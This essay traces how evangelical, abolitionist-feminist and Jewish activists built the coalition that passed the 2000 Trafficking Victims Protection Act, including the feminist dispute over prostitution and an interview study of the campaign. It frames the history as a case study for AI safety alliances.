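# The evangelical–feminist coalition behind the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000, and what it suggests for AI safety alliances

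## Human trafficking and the quarrel over prostitution in the 1990s

The Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000, or TVPA, was the first comprehensive United States law against human trafficking, the trade in people for forced labor or forced sex. It protected victims, created new crimes, and required the State Department to rank foreign governments every year by their efforts against trafficking. The House passed the final bill 371 to 1 and the Senate 95 to 0. President Bill Clinton signed it on October 28, 2000.

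Much of the pressure for the law came from an unusual alliance of conservative Christians, feminists who wanted to end prostitution, Jewish groups and members of both parties. The Christians and the feminists opposed each other on abortion and many other issues. The allies had not settled whether prostitution is itself trafficking, and officials and activists argued about that for the next two decades. Since 2025 American conservatives and progressives have formed comparable alliances over artificial intelligence. The trafficking campaign is an older case they can study from the choice of the issue to the long aftermath.

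### What trafficking means

Campaigners in the 1990s had no agreed definition of trafficking. *Underlying Motives, Moral Agendas and Unlikely Partnerships* (Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas, 2012), which draws on interviews with 21 people involved in US trafficking policy, notes that people used the word interchangeably with illegal immigration, modern slavery and prostitution. The definition that most governments now follow comes from a United Nations protocol of November 2000, a few weeks after the American law.

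*Trafficking in persons and smuggling of migrants* (2018), a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), breaks that definition into an act, a means and a purpose. The act is recruiting, moving, harboring or receiving a person. The means can be force, threats, abduction, fraud or the abuse of someone's vulnerability. The purpose is exploitation, which covers prostitution and other sexual exploitation, forced labor, slavery, servitude and the removal of organs. A prosecutor has to show the purpose and at least one act and one means, but doesn't have to show the means if the victim is under eighteen.

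Smuggling and trafficking are separate crimes, though they often share routes. A smuggler sells a migrant an illegal border crossing and generally loses interest after collecting the fee. A trafficker makes money by exploiting the person afterward, and trafficking need not involve a border crossing. The law treats smuggling as an offense against the state whose border the migrant crosses, and trafficking as an offense against the victim. Smuggling can turn into trafficking, as when a man pays for passage and then finds himself locked in a workshop, working off a debt he never agreed to.

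That workshop matters because the sex trade got most of the public attention. Theresa Loar, the State Department's senior coordinator for international women's issues under Clinton, described recruiters who would collect children from an Indian village with promises to their parents, then split them up among rug factories, farms and brothels. Her interview is in *Breaking Chains Fighting Trafficking in Persons* (2014), an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. Traffickers hide what they do, so nobody has good figures on how many victims go into each kind of work. Berman, in *The Left, the Right, and the Prostitute* (2006), cites an International Labour Organization estimate that 43 percent of trafficked people ended up in commercial sexual exploitation. Even if that estimate is far off, a law that covered only brothels would have missed many victims.

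### Two feminist positions on prostitution

The name of the activity at the center of the quarrel is itself in dispute. People who want to end it say "prostitution", as most laws do, while people who regard it as a job say "sex work".

Abolitionist feminists hold that prostitution is inherently exploitative and that governments should work to end it. Their leading organization was the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women (CATW), which grew out of a 1988 conference that Women Against Pornography and other American feminist groups organized. Equality Now, an international women's rights group based in New York, took the same side and campaigned against sex tourism.

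Janice Raymond, CATW's co-executive director, made the abolitionist case at length in an interview with Angela Miles for the journal *Canadian Woman Studies*. She observed that traffickers take women from the Philippines to the United States and Western Europe, but nobody takes American women to the Philippines. Raymond did not think the women freely chose prostitution, since most were poor, usually uneducated, and turned to it to survive. She also pointed out that people who condemn the sale of a seventeen-year-old girl seem to think her violation becomes a choice when she turns eighteen.

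She backed this with two CATW studies, for which researchers interviewed almost 200 trafficked women in five countries. With one or two exceptions, someone else had arranged the journey, whether a trafficking network, a husband or a boyfriend. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because CATW was interviewing women it already counted as trafficked, and such a sample cannot show how many others had traveled on their own initiative.

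Raymond's legal argument is harder to answer. If the law punishes only forced prostitution, a woman has to prove that someone forced her, while the man who brought her can point to her consent. Many women do consent to something. They may have sold sex at home and expect to do so abroad, with very little idea of what awaits them. That first agreement is then used against them in court. *Put in Harm's Way*, a book chapter by Raymond and a co-author, adds that a consent test sorts victims into the deserving, who can prove force, and the undeserving, who cannot. Later experience gives this argument some support, as UNODC reports that consent is often a central focus of trials even in countries whose law declares it irrelevant. Raymond had found a real problem, but the same observation suggests that a better definition does not solve it.

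Abolitionists did not want to jail women in prostitution. CATW wanted governments to stop penalizing them, prosecute buyers, pimps and traffickers, and pay for the housing and other help that would let the women leave.

Sex-worker-rights feminists distinguish trafficking from voluntary sex work and want labor protection for those who do it. Their main international organization was the Global Alliance Against Traffic in Women (GAATW), launched in 1994 at a conference in Chiang Mai, Thailand. According to Gerasimov (2020), its founders were feminists, mostly from the Global South, who started it after living in richer countries as students, migrants and asylum seekers and seeing what their less privileged compatriots went through there. One of the first questions its members considered was whether trafficking and prostitution are synonymous, and they decided they were not.

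On this view, the wrong in trafficking is the deceit, violence, debt bondage and confinement that the trafficker inflicts on a person. These are as bad in a private kitchen or a garment shop as in a brothel. Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas quote two Dutch proponents, Marjan Wijers and Marieke van Doorninck, who hold that "it is not the work, as such, that violates women's human rights". GAATW's *Human rights standards for the treatment of trafficked persons*, from January 1999, therefore cover victims of involuntary servitude and forced labor of every kind, and call on states to give them legal protection and compensation.

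The practical argument concerns what happens when a government decides that every migrant sex worker is a victim and sends in the police. Cohen, in *Ominous Convergence* (2005), written for the Guttmacher Institute, a research organization that supports reproductive rights, warns that "rescuing" adult women from brothels against their will can end their health care and their livelihood. Cohen also cites the Center for Health and Gender Equity, which observed that women who resist rescue may have no other way to feed their families. The case for sex workers' rights can therefore start from the same poverty that Raymond described and reach the opposite policy.

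The two camps were closer on actual cases than their language suggests. Both condemned the recruiter who promises a waitressing job and locks the woman in a brothel. If deceit and debt bondage count as trafficking, as Wijers and van Doorninck held, a woman who agreed to sex work and was then held captive is a victim on both accounts, and the camps disagree only about who has to prove it. The hard case is the adult who knows what the work is, takes it because she is poor, and can leave. Abolitionists think her poverty makes her consent meaningless. Their opponents reply that poverty pushes people into most bad jobs, and that closing the brothel leaves her poorer.

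Some people in Washington fit neither camp. One person Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas interviewed despised prostitution and thought it inherently harmful, but could not call it slavery "when somebody can ultimately walk away". Loar believed prostitution was exploitative and should be illegal, but she objected to people who wanted to turn an agreement on trafficking into one against all prostitution.

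### Evangelicals, feminists and abortion

Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible, and by the 1990s they were among the Republican Party's most important supporters. Three of their organizations matter most here. The National Association of Evangelicals is an umbrella group for denominations and churches. The Southern Baptist Convention is the country's largest Protestant denomination. Prison Fellowship is a ministry to prisoners that Charles Colson, a former aide to President Nixon, founded after his own prison term.

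These organizations and the feminist ones saw each other as enemies, mainly because of abortion. Evangelical leaders regarded abortion as the killing of a child and wanted it banned. Feminists, including the abolitionists, considered access to it necessary for women's equality. According to Berman, conservative Christian groups also promoted abstinence outside marriage, while some abolitionist feminist groups supported family planning and condom use to prevent HIV.

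Yet both could condemn the sex trade, for different reasons. Evangelicals believed that sex belongs within marriage and that every person bears the image of God, so a man who buys sex both sins and degrades someone God made. Concerned Women for America, a conservative Christian group, called prostitution "a form of slavery", as Cohen reports. Abolitionist feminists saw the trade as an institution of male power, in which men as a class buy access to women as a class. They also thought the traditional family, which evangelicals wanted to restore along with sexual morality, was part of the problem. But both groups agreed that governments should not legalize prostitution, that the police should go after pimps, and that a woman's apparent consent did very little to make prostitution acceptable.

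Berman, a critic of the alliance, thinks Christian conservatives also treated trafficking as proof of a wider moral collapse, which they blamed on the sexual liberation of the 1960s. That helps explain why the issue appealed to them, but it does not show that their concern for the victims was insincere. The feminists who worked with them did not need to share this view. Raymond told Miles that it is a mistake to judge a cause by who else supports it. The Vatican had opposed the 2003 Iraq war, she said, and nobody accused the antiwar movement of being in league with the Catholic Church.

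Christian and feminist campaigners had joined forces before, in the early twentieth century, against what they called white slavery. In 1910 they won a federal law, the Mann Act, which banned taking women across state lines for "immoral purposes".

### How the issue reached the White House

Trafficking reached the US government's agenda as a women's rights issue. In September 1995 the UN held its Fourth World Conference on Women in Beijing, where governments adopted a Platform for Action. In paragraph 122, which Stakeholder Forum's *Toolkit for Women* reproduces, they called the suppression of trafficking for the sex trade "a matter of pressing international concern". They also called for strengthening a 1949 UN convention that punishes anyone who procures another person for prostitution, even with that person's consent. Abolitionists liked the convention because it applied regardless of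 consent. Feminist groups at Beijing clashed over whether to distinguish forced from voluntary trafficking, and they continued the argument in their own countries.

Just before the conference, President Clinton had set up the President's Interagency Council on Women to make sure American officials kept the promises they made there. Madeleine Albright chaired it as secretary of state, Hillary Clinton was honorary chair, and Loar became its director. Trafficking became a pressing concern for Loar in July 1997, at the first conference of Vital Voices, a US program to support women in new democracies. She and her colleagues then worked out a strategy of prevention, protection and prosecution, which meant warning people at risk, looking after victims and punishing traffickers.

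Clinton set out his administration's policy on trafficking in a directive to his cabinet on March 11, 1998 (White House, *Steps to Combat Violence Against Women and Trafficking in Women and Girls*, 1998). He told the President's Interagency Council on Women to coordinate policy across the government in consultation with nongovernmental groups. He told the attorney general to review whether existing criminal law was adequate, and to consider temporary or permanent legal status for victims who had none. Without legal status, a witness who expected deportation had little reason to go to the police. He also told the State Department to work with Ukraine on a joint strategy that other countries could copy.

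The directive's title mentions only women and girls, but its text lists sweatshop labor and domestic servitude alongside "forced prostitution". Abolitionists objected to that last phrase because it implies that some prostitution is not forced. One activist told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas that liberal academic feminists had shaped the Council's thinking early, and that groups like hers had to try to undo a definition that was already fixed. Abolitionists could also turn to Congress, where Representative Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican and a leading opponent of abortion, was taking up the issue. So was a coalition that Michael Horowitz of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, had built to pass a law on religious freedom abroad.

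### Timeline, 1995 to 2000

- **August 1995:** Clinton creates the President's Interagency Council on Women.
- **September 1995:** Governments adopt the Platform for Action at the Beijing women's conference.
- **July 1997:** Trafficking comes up as a major concern at the first Vital Voices conference.
- **March 11, 1998:** Clinton issues his directive on violence against women and trafficking.
- **October 1998:** Congress passes the International Religious Freedom Act, the earlier success of Horowitz's coalition.
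- **1999:** Governments begin negotiating the UN trafficking protocol in Vienna.
- **September 14, 1999:** Smith's subcommittee holds a hearing, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Trafficking of Women and Children in the International Sex Trade* (1999). Loar testifies, as do Gary Haugen of the Christian group International Justice Mission and Anita Sharma Bhattarai, a trafficking survivor from Nepal.
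- **November 8, 1999:** Smith introduces the bill that becomes the TVPA.
- **October 6, 2000:** The House passes the final version, 371 to 1.
- **October 11, 2000:** The Senate passes it, 95 to 0. The same day Clinton (2000), in *Statement on Congressional Action on Victims of Trafficking and Violence Protection Legislation*, congratulates Congress on "its bipartisan work".
- **October 28, 2000:** Clinton signs the law.

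## Choosing the issue and recruiting the allies

Michael Horowitz and his allies had worked together for about three years before they took up trafficking. They had first campaigned against the persecution of Christians abroad, and their success shaped how they chose their next issue and whom they recruited.

### The religious freedom campaign

Horowitz, who is Jewish, had been chief counsel of the White House budget office under President Reagan. In those years he also worked to keep American pressure on the Soviet Union to let Jews emigrate. Christianity Today's *Operation Human Rights* (2004) traces his later strategy to that experience, which taught him that tyrannical governments are often weak and may give way when outsiders confront them. The article, by the magazine's editor, David Neff, reviews *Freeing God's Children*, a history of the coalition by Allen Hertzke, a political scientist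 at the University of Oklahoma. Hertzke calls Horowitz "brash, blunt, bombastic" and "relentless in political pursuit".

By 1995 Horowitz was at the Hudson Institute, phoning and faxing evangelical leaders about the persecution of Christians in certain Muslim and Communist countries. He could not understand why mission agencies kept quiet. They did so because missionaries need the host government's permission, and public criticism could end their work. On January 23, 1996, delegates at a National Association of Evangelicals meeting in Washington approved a statement of principles on persecution. During the meeting, other evangelical leaders lobbied the White House.

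Evangelicals had little experience of this kind of politics, so Horowitz found them Jewish and Catholic partners who had more. Hertzke told David Neff in an interview, *Building Alliances to Save Lives* (2004), that the Jewish leaders would work with almost anyone on a single issue, whereas some evangelical leaders disliked any coalition that might include a senator as firmly pro-choice as Barbara Boxer. Jewish support for persecuted Christians, he said, also made evangelicals more confident that the cause was not favoritism. Jewish leaders could also reach liberal Democrats. Rabbi David Saperstein of the Religious Action Center of Reform Judaism, for instance, could talk to Paul Wellstone, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, about Chris Smith's trafficking bill.

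Congress passed the International Religious Freedom Act in October 1998, after evangelicals had fought one another over two rival bills. The final act combined the two, one of which threatened blunt penalties against governments that persecuted religious believers, while the other left more room for diplomacy. Hertzke told Neff that the coalition was so new and fragile that it could have failed at this point, and that winning convinced its members they could make a difference.

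### From Sudan to the sex trade

One participant told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas that the victory "established an appetite for building hard left/hard right coalitions". Another said that once a campaign has joined the hard left to the hard right, "you can capture the soft middle". This is probably because moderate legislators worry most about activists on their own side. If activists on both sides want the same bill, a moderate in either party can support it safely and would find it hard to justify opposing it. The method works only on issues where the two extremes already want the same thing, or can believe for a while that they do.

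The TVPA's lopsided votes fit this theory, but they are weak evidence for it. WORLD's *No Sale* (2000), a Christian news magazine article, reported during the campaign that hardly anyone outright opposed fighting the sex trade. The opponents objected to particular provisions.

According to the same participant, the group then looked for another human rights issue, "something to transport the coalition over", and chose Sudan, which had been in civil war for many years. The left cared about genocide and peace, and the right cared about the persecution of Christians in the south. Southern Sudanese were also being enslaved, and soon pastors and rabbis across the United States were preaching against slavery. The group thought that after introducing Americans to slavery in Sudan, it could introduce them to trafficking as well.

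Someone else in the coalition remembered this differently, telling Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas, "They weren't really looking for a new project, but this one hit them". Press reports may explain the difference. According to Christianity Today's *'Odd Couple' Politics* (2000), Horowitz knew he had found his next issue when he read a headline from Israel about traffickers bringing 100,000 women out of Russia. Richard Cizik of the National Association of Evangelicals later said the cause "just jumped off the pages of the newspaper", as quoted in *The Rhetoric of Revelation*, an article on a century of newspaper exposés of the sex trade.

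The magazine did not name the paper that Horowitz read. One candidate is Michael Specter's *Traffickers' New Cargo* (1998), published in the *New York Times* on January 11, which opens in the Israeli town of Ramle and describes how criminal gangs sold Slavic women after the fall of Communism. If Horowitz read that report, trafficking caught his attention nine months before the religious freedom act passed. The participant who described the search as moving from Sudan to trafficking also dated the decision to 1998, so a search that began only after the act passed would have taken less than three months. The search and the earlier campaign probably overlapped, and people who told the story years later made the sequence neater than it was.

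A former congressional staffer gave Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas a harsher explanation of the timing. The staffer said that people began to care after a *New York Times* article about white women in slavery, but had ignored the victims when they "were Blacks and Latin". Specter's own report mentions that Asian women had been the basic commodity of the trade for decades, so the existence of trafficking doesn't explain the new attention. But the campaigners did not focus only on white victims, and the survivors they brought before audiences in Washington came from Mexico and Nepal.

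Participants also believed, with only partial justification, that the left was neglecting the issue. Governments had condemned the trade at Beijing in 1995, and Clinton's officials had been working on it since 1997. On March 10, 1998, the day before Clinton's directive, Wellstone and Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, submitted a resolution on the trade in women, printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 82* (1998). The resolution would not have had the force of law, and nobody had yet passed a comprehensive statute. One conservative told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas that feminists had made no progress because they were "cannibalizing each other over the prostitution issue", and that conservatives could shame them into cooperating. A member of the liberal feminist camp recalled that the right had set out in this period to take an issue that liberals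 had looked after.

Horowitz wanted the bill to cover only the sex trade. Religion News Service's *Religious activists target international sex trade* (1999) quotes him calling it "just commercial rape", unlike economic trafficking, which in his view could involve free will. He argued that a bill covering both would guarantee stalemate, and he suspected that the White House wanted one. The narrow focus suited both evangelicals and abolitionist feminists. But Horowitz was wrong about the stalemate, because the law Congress passed in 2000 also covered forced labor.

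### The Capitol meeting and the route to the feminists

In May 1999 Horowitz called a strategy meeting in a private room in the US Capitol. Hertzke describes it in his book, and the journalist Melissa Gira Grant retells his account in *Beyond Strange Bedfellows* (2018), published in The Public Eye, a magazine about the political right. Charles Colson of Prison Fellowship opened with a prayer. Richard Land of the Southern Baptist Convention, Cizik, and William Bennett, a conservative commentator and Reagan's former education secretary, also attended. Representative Smith came with Dick Armey, the House majority leader, who promised a vote on Smith's bill. The two guests from outside the conservative world were Saperstein and Laura Lederer, a longtime women's rights advocate.

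Armey's promise gave Smith's bill a path through the Republican House before any large feminist organization had joined the campaign. Supporters still needed Democrats, above all President Clinton, who would have to sign the bill and whose officials opposed its sanctions on foreign governments. Prominent feminists had a good deal of influence over Democrats, while conservative Christians had little.

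Lederer was the person to reach those feminists because she had credentials with the women's movement. She had edited *Take Back the Night*, a feminist collection on pornography, and had begun tracking prostitution rings while in law school about twenty years earlier. By 1999 she directed the Protection Project, a research program of Harvard's Kennedy School with an office in Washington. Her team collected trafficking laws, court cases, police records and sex-tour advertisements from around the world, which the campaign could use as evidence. Feminist organizations were the first to support the work.

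According to Hertzke, Lederer thought Equality Now would be the best group to recruit first because of its connection to *Ms.* magazine editor Gloria Steinem, who could bring in other well-known feminists. The group also had its own reasons to be interested. According to Grant's article in The Public Eye, its founder, Jessica Neuwirth, had left Amnesty International frustrated that it paid too little attention to women's issues such as prostitution and female genital mutilation.

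The plan took some months to work. In August 1999 evangelicals were still "trying to forge a coalition" with feminists, as Christianity Today's *Alliance Targets Sex Trafficking* (1999) puts it, and some feminist groups wanted the legislation to legalize prostitution. In September, according to Religion News Service, the supporters of Smith's bill were mostly conservative religious activists, most of whom had worked on the religious freedom act. By January 2000, Equality Now had gathered signatures from ten leading feminists for a letter against the administration's definition of trafficking. The signers included Steinem, Patricia Ireland of the National Organization for Women (NOW), Eleanor Smeal of the Feminist Majority Foundation and Gloria Feldt, president of Planned Parenthood, the country's best-known abortion provider.

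The people who signed that letter were backing Equality Now, not joining Horowitz's coalition. That same month, Equality Now publicly condemned Colson and Bennett for using the issue against Hillary Clinton. Lederer reached the famous signers through an organization they trusted, and most of them never had to deal with the evangelicals directly.

Horowitz's network also attracted Donna Hughes, who held a chair in women's studies at the University of Rhode Island and wrote for the conservative *National Review*. Hughes and the feminist Phyllis Chesler later argued in the *Washington Post* that feminists should stop "demonizing" conservative and faith-based groups, which could be better allies on some issues than the liberal left.

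Evangelical leaders in Washington were easier to recruit than local pastors. The campaign invited about 100 Washington-area religious leaders to hear two survivors speak on September 13, 1999, and none came. Cizik told Religion News Service that many pastors did not want to use the words "sex" and "child" in the same sentence. By March 2000, his association was trying to involve ordinary churchgoers by collecting a million keys, one for each person it believed traffickers forced into prostitution every year.

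### The Initiative Against Sexual Trafficking

The campaign's most visible public body was the Initiative Against Sexual Trafficking, which aimed to raise awareness of the trade. WORLD's *Coming together for all the right reasons*, which accompanied the magazine's main article in the spring of 2000, lists 28 members. The main article gives the total as 29. The members were:

- **Churches and fellowships of churches:** Assemblies of God, Christian and Missionary Alliance, Church of the Nazarene, Elim Fellowship, Evangelical Congregational Church, Evangelical Methodist Church, International Pentecostal Church of Christ, Pentecostal Church of God, Primitive Methodist Church, United Church of Christ.
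- **Other religious bodies:** National Association of Evangelicals, National Council of Churches, National Religious Broadcasters, Religious Freedom Coalition, World Evangelical Fellowship Commission on Women's Concerns.
- **Policy and advocacy groups:** Concerned Women for America, Ethics and Public Policy Center, Free Congress Foundation, Freedom House, Institute on Religion and Democracy, Institute on Religion and Public Policy, Justice Fellowship (Colson's policy group).
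- **Women's and children's groups:** Captive Daughters, Damaris Project, ECPAT (which campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children), Equality Now, Feminists for Life of America, US Fund for UNICEF.

Other sources broadly support this list but confirm few of the names. Religion News Service's *Churches Rally Against Sexual Trafficking* (2000) covers a rally the Initiative sponsored on March 8, 2000, with speakers from the National Association of Evangelicals and Captive Daughters. Its reporter called the Initiative a group of faith-based and human rights organizations. NACSW, an association of Christian social workers, gives the number of partners as more than 30 in *Lisa L. Thompson*, its biography of the Initiative's later director, and adds child advocacy groups to the description. Neither source mentions feminists.

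Equality Now was the only large feminist organization on the list. Feminists for Life was also on it, but that group opposes abortion, so it did little to connect the coalition to the mainstream women's movement. WORLD made the feminist presence look bigger by describing Equality Now as a "consortium" that included Ireland, Smeal and Steinem, but it was a separate organization whose letter they had signed. The list omits the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women, the leading abolitionist group, and includes no Jewish organization, although Horowitz and Saperstein were central to the campaign.

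Members did not have to support Smith's bill either. The National Council of Churches, which represents mainline Protestant and Orthodox denominations, had opposed the bill's sanctions in 1999. One of its Washington representatives called any measure that threatened to cut aid "mean-spirited", because poverty often drives women into the sex trade. The Council could still join a body meant to publicize the problem.

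### What each partner stood to gain

Trafficking gave evangelical leaders a cause that outsiders could admire. They had already spoken about human rights through the issue of religious freedom, but mostly about Christian victims. Now they could defend people of any faith, and Hertzke thinks evangelicals win credibility when they help people outside their own faith. Trafficking also touched their beliefs about sex. The anthropologist Alicia Peters, whom Grant quotes, argues that the sexual side of trafficking attracted Smith and other conservatives more than the coercion did.

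Abolitionist feminists were losing the argument inside the Clinton administration, but they gained a hearing from Republican leaders in Congress, who could help them get the prosecutions of pimps and traffickers they wanted. They had also spent years fighting other feminists over pornography and sex work. The sociologist Elizabeth Bernstein thinks they expected to do better by moving the dispute over prostitution into the field of human rights.

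Lederer believed women's groups did not appreciate how much the partnership had helped them. She told WORLD that without it "they would not be getting attention internationally". But she had also seen feminist interest in her work wane as Christian organizations joined, and she attributed the discomfort mostly to the coming presidential election. Feminists who generally supported the administration had reason to worry, since Christianity Today reported that Republicans saw trafficking as an issue on which Clinton was vulnerable. Republicans, unlike the feminists, therefore stood to gain from the campaign even if no bill passed.

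Groups that already worked with victims stood to gain in more practical ways. The US Fund for UNICEF joined after finding evidence that traffickers were selling Kosovo Albanian refugees, including girls under fifteen, as prostitutes in Italy. Jewish leaders such as Saperstein had less to gain politically. Hertzke traces their commitment to the memory of times when the American government found the persecution of Jews inconvenient.

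### Two accounts of the coalition's origin

Hertzke presents the alliance as a humanitarian movement that taught evangelicals to work with people they fought on domestic issues. He told Neff it was "the most important human-rights movement in our times". Horowitz approached him at a conference in January 1998 and urged him to chronicle the movement. Hertzke became what he calls a "participant-observer" and felt a duty to get the story out. The word "providential" appears repeatedly in his book. His closeness to the movement gave him access to private meetings and made him an admirer of the people he was studying.

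Grant argues that Horowitz wanted from the start to unite conservatives and liberals, and that trafficking was "the vehicle". The issue offered both sides a new identity, as "neither preachers nor scolds, but defenders of human rights". The Public Eye's publisher, Political Research Associates, is a critic of the right, and Grant's article treats most of the campaign's results as harmful. She still relies on Hertzke for much of her account of the Capitol meeting and what followed. Grant and Hertzke disagree mainly about motive.

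The best support for Grant comes from inside the coalition. The participant who wanted something to "transport the coalition over" was describing a vehicle in almost the same terms as Grant, and the person who asked which human rights issues the left was neglecting was choosing a cause partly for its political position. The group that passed the religious freedom act existed before the trafficking campaign, and many of its members kept working together.

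A coalition can look for an issue and still care about the one it finds. If trafficking had been only a means of uniting left and right, Horowitz could have dropped it after the law passed in 2000. He was still negotiating the law's renewal in 2008. That year *The Power of One-Plus-Many Produced Historic Anti-Trafficking Legislation*, a column in the conservative outlet Townhall, credited him with holding the alliance together for more than a decade. Hertzke also disputes that a single coalition moved from cause to cause. He described "floating coalitions" whose members changed with the issue, with evangelical and Jewish groups the most constant.

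Grant's argument fits the feminists least well. Lobasz (2012), in *Victims, Villains, and the Virtuous*, traces feminist and religious networks against prostitution back to the late 1970s, long before Horowitz began phoning evangelicals. Lederer had been collecting evidence for two decades, and Neuwirth had founded an organization partly because existing human rights groups neglected prostitution. Horowitz may have wanted a coalition before he chose trafficking as its issue, but Lederer and Neuwirth were already working on the issue and needed allies with power in Congress.

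## Keeping opponents in one campaign

Horowitz and Lederer's allies agreed about the sex trade but distrusted each other on most other subjects, and they had to keep supporting one bill until Congress voted on it. A member of the coalition told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas that the organizers had concluded "we don't have to bring them together as one happy coalition", because the two wings were too uneasy with each other over abortion for that ever to work. So the organizers kept the coalition loose and used one person as "the conduit" for each wing.

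### Conduits and buffers

Conduits let people work together who would have refused to meet. An evangelical leader could tell someone he trusted what his side needed from the bill, and that person could tell the feminists. The interviews are anonymous and the researchers do not name the conduits, but other accounts suggest who did much of this work. Hertzke told Neff that Horowitz was a "bridge" between evangelical leaders and feminist and Jewish leaders. The feminists trusted Lederer, and Saperstein could talk to liberal Democrats.

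The benefits showed in January 2000, when the Clinton administration wanted the UN protocol to leave out "voluntary prostitution". On January 7 Land, Colson and other conservatives signed a letter of protest, and the ten leading feminists Equality Now had recruited sent a separate one making the same objection. The White House received the same complaint from its opponents and some of its best-known supporters, and no feminist had to sign alongside Colson. Feminists had already approached the Senate on their own. *Trafficking in Meaning* (Peters 2010), a dissertation on how officials and aid groups understood the TVPA, describes a 1999 letter to Senator Wellstone from Neuwirth, Steinem, the presidents of NOW and Planned Parenthood, and Dorchen Leidholdt of CATW.

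Equality Now rebuked Colson and Bennett for the column in the *Wall Street Journal*, which appeared three days after the conservatives' letter. A closer partnership might have broken up over it, but Equality Now had never vouched for Colson, so it could denounce him and keep supporting the bill. That spring, *WORLD* still listed both Equality Now and Colson's policy group as members of the Initiative Against Sexual Trafficking. Horowitz told *Christianity Today* in March that the alliance was "somewhat vulnerable, but remarkably cohesive".

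The arrangement made the campaign dependent on a few people. It also meant that each wing learned about the other largely from intermediaries, who wanted the alliance to last and had little reason to pass on alarming news.

Some organizations also acted as buffers between the coalition's wings. One person told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas that "what made it work was there were buffer zones", and that their own organization had been one, working with groups that disagreed with the other wings so deeply that they wanted to stay away from them. The same person called the coalition "very impressive" and also difficult. A buffer has to get along with everyone, so it is likely to contain the more moderate members, whom the coalition later had the most trouble keeping. Some left the coalition, some stopped working on trafficking legislation altogether, and others stayed on strained terms with the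 hard-liners.

### Two kinds of silence

The allies knew one another's views on abortion and openly agreed to set it aside. They gave up little by doing so in 1999 and 2000, because a trafficking bill could pass without mentioning abortion. But the agreement did not bind anyone who came later, and abortion became an issue again when Congress had to renew the law after 2011.

The members had no such agreement on prostitution. Some wanted to end all prostitution and did not tell the rest. "We all knew what we were about", one of them told Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas, "but we weren't ever having these discussions out loud." The researchers conclude that the abolitionists thought this aim too volatile to discuss and kept it quiet until the law had passed. This made it easier to recruit people who wanted a law against slavery but would have hesitated to join a crusade against prostitution.

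Several of those people were bitter afterward. One, who had come to trafficking through an interest in domestic violence, thought that the United States had let the issue "get hijacked by this weird agenda" just as many other countries were adopting anti-trafficking agreements. Another said, "We have created a monster", and described slander and some of the hardest politics they had ever seen. This person thought the worst came after George W. Bush took office, when people in the movement "became little kings".

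It is unclear how badly the abolitionists misled their partners, because they said a good deal in public. Peters quotes the column by Colson and Bennett, which argued that prostitution exploits women "whether they consent to it or not". The feminists' letter to Wellstone asked him to treat moving anyone for sexual exploitation as trafficking, with or without consent. Anyone in the campaign who followed the newspapers in January 2000 could have known what these allies believed about prostitution. It was harder to know what they would do with the law after it passed, and whether fighting prostitution would become its main purpose. By the time of the interviews, the Bush administration had shown how the law would be used, and people who disliked the result may have remembered being more surprised than they were.

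Open disagreement also damages trust less than a hidden aim does. No one in the study complained that a partner had deceived them about abortion.

### The evidence from inside the coalition

The main source for these arrangements is Bromfield and Capous-Desyllas, who used interviews from Bromfield's doctoral research, which ended in 2007. To find participants, the researchers searched a database for congressional hearings on human trafficking between 1995 and 2000. They found four, with 35 testimonies, speakers and statements, and from these listed 27 people, 12 of whom took part. Participants then suggested nine others who had been important but had not testified in public (snowball sampling).

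The final group consisted of nine people from government, nine from nongovernmental organizations, two academics and a journalist. Twelve interviews were by telephone and nine in person. They averaged an hour and a half, and the longest lasted four and a half hours. The researchers asked everyone the same open-ended questions about trafficking, trafficking legislation and how the TVPA came to be.

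They analyzed the answers with the Advocacy Coalition Framework, a theory of policymaking that the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed. In this theory, the important unit in politics is a group of people who share beliefs about a policy and coordinate their efforts to some real degree. Legislators, officials, academics, journalists and activists can all belong to the same coalition. What holds it together is its members' "policy core beliefs", their basic convictions about the problem and what government should do about it. The researchers therefore listed ten components of such beliefs, coded each person's answers for them, and sorted the participants accordingly. They found three groupings:

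- **The liberal feminist coalition** was small and included academics, human rights groups and some officials, among them the President's Interagency Council on Women. Its members took the sex-worker-rights position.
- **The pragmatic coalition** was a loose set of officials and nonprofit organizations that wanted effective prosecutions and usable services for victims, including victims of forced labor. One member had no patience either with "sex worker types" who thought women needed no protection or with feminists who called all prostitution rape. Another said that she had met very few women who matched the television image of a victim who is deceived, sold and locked up. Many had known they would be in prostitution and were desperate to help their families.
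- **The left–right coalition** joined conservative Christians, abolitionist feminists, human rights groups, academics and members of both parties. The researchers credit it with the law's passage.

The study has several weaknesses. Participants were recalling events from years earlier, after a change of president had altered what the law meant in practice. Because they are anonymous, a reader cannot tell whether two complaints about deception came from two people or from one. The researchers are also critics of the law, so the quotations are more reliable than the labels attached to them. They describe the law as passing in a "fervor of outrage and hysteria", call current anti-trafficking efforts futile, and want Congress to remove "anti-prostitution ideology" from the legislation.

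Their account of the coalition's purpose is also inconsistent. They first write that its "primary mission was to equate human trafficking with prostitution". Five pages later they report that its members did not all share the same goals, beyond passing some kind of trafficking law. Both statements could be true if the first describes a core of committed abolitionists and the second describes everyone who worked with them, but that reading fits poorly with their theory. If shared beliefs hold a coalition together, people who did not equate trafficking with prostitution were never really in it, yet some of the study's most vivid testimony about life inside the coalition comes from them. The bill, rather than shared beliefs, must have kept these members in the coalition.

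Berman, who relied mainly on published sources, argues that evangelicals and abolitionist feminists agreed on how to understand prostitution, and that this shared view "creates the bond" between them. Her explanation fits the committed core well, but it cannot account for the pragmatists, the human rights groups or the members who later felt used, and the coalition needed them too.

### Whittier's theory of movements that cooperate and oppose each other

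Sociologists who study alliances between movements usually find that partners have compatible outlooks. Even modest differences, such as those between labor unions and environmentalists, can make cooperation hard. The sociologist Nancy Whittier argues in *Rethinking Coalitions* that the word "coalition" has been used for too many kinds of relationship. She sorts these relationships into nine types using two separate questions: whether two movements have compatible ideologies and collective identities (their values and their sense of who they are), and whether they work toward a shared goal, ignore each other or fight.

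| | Compatible | Neutral | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
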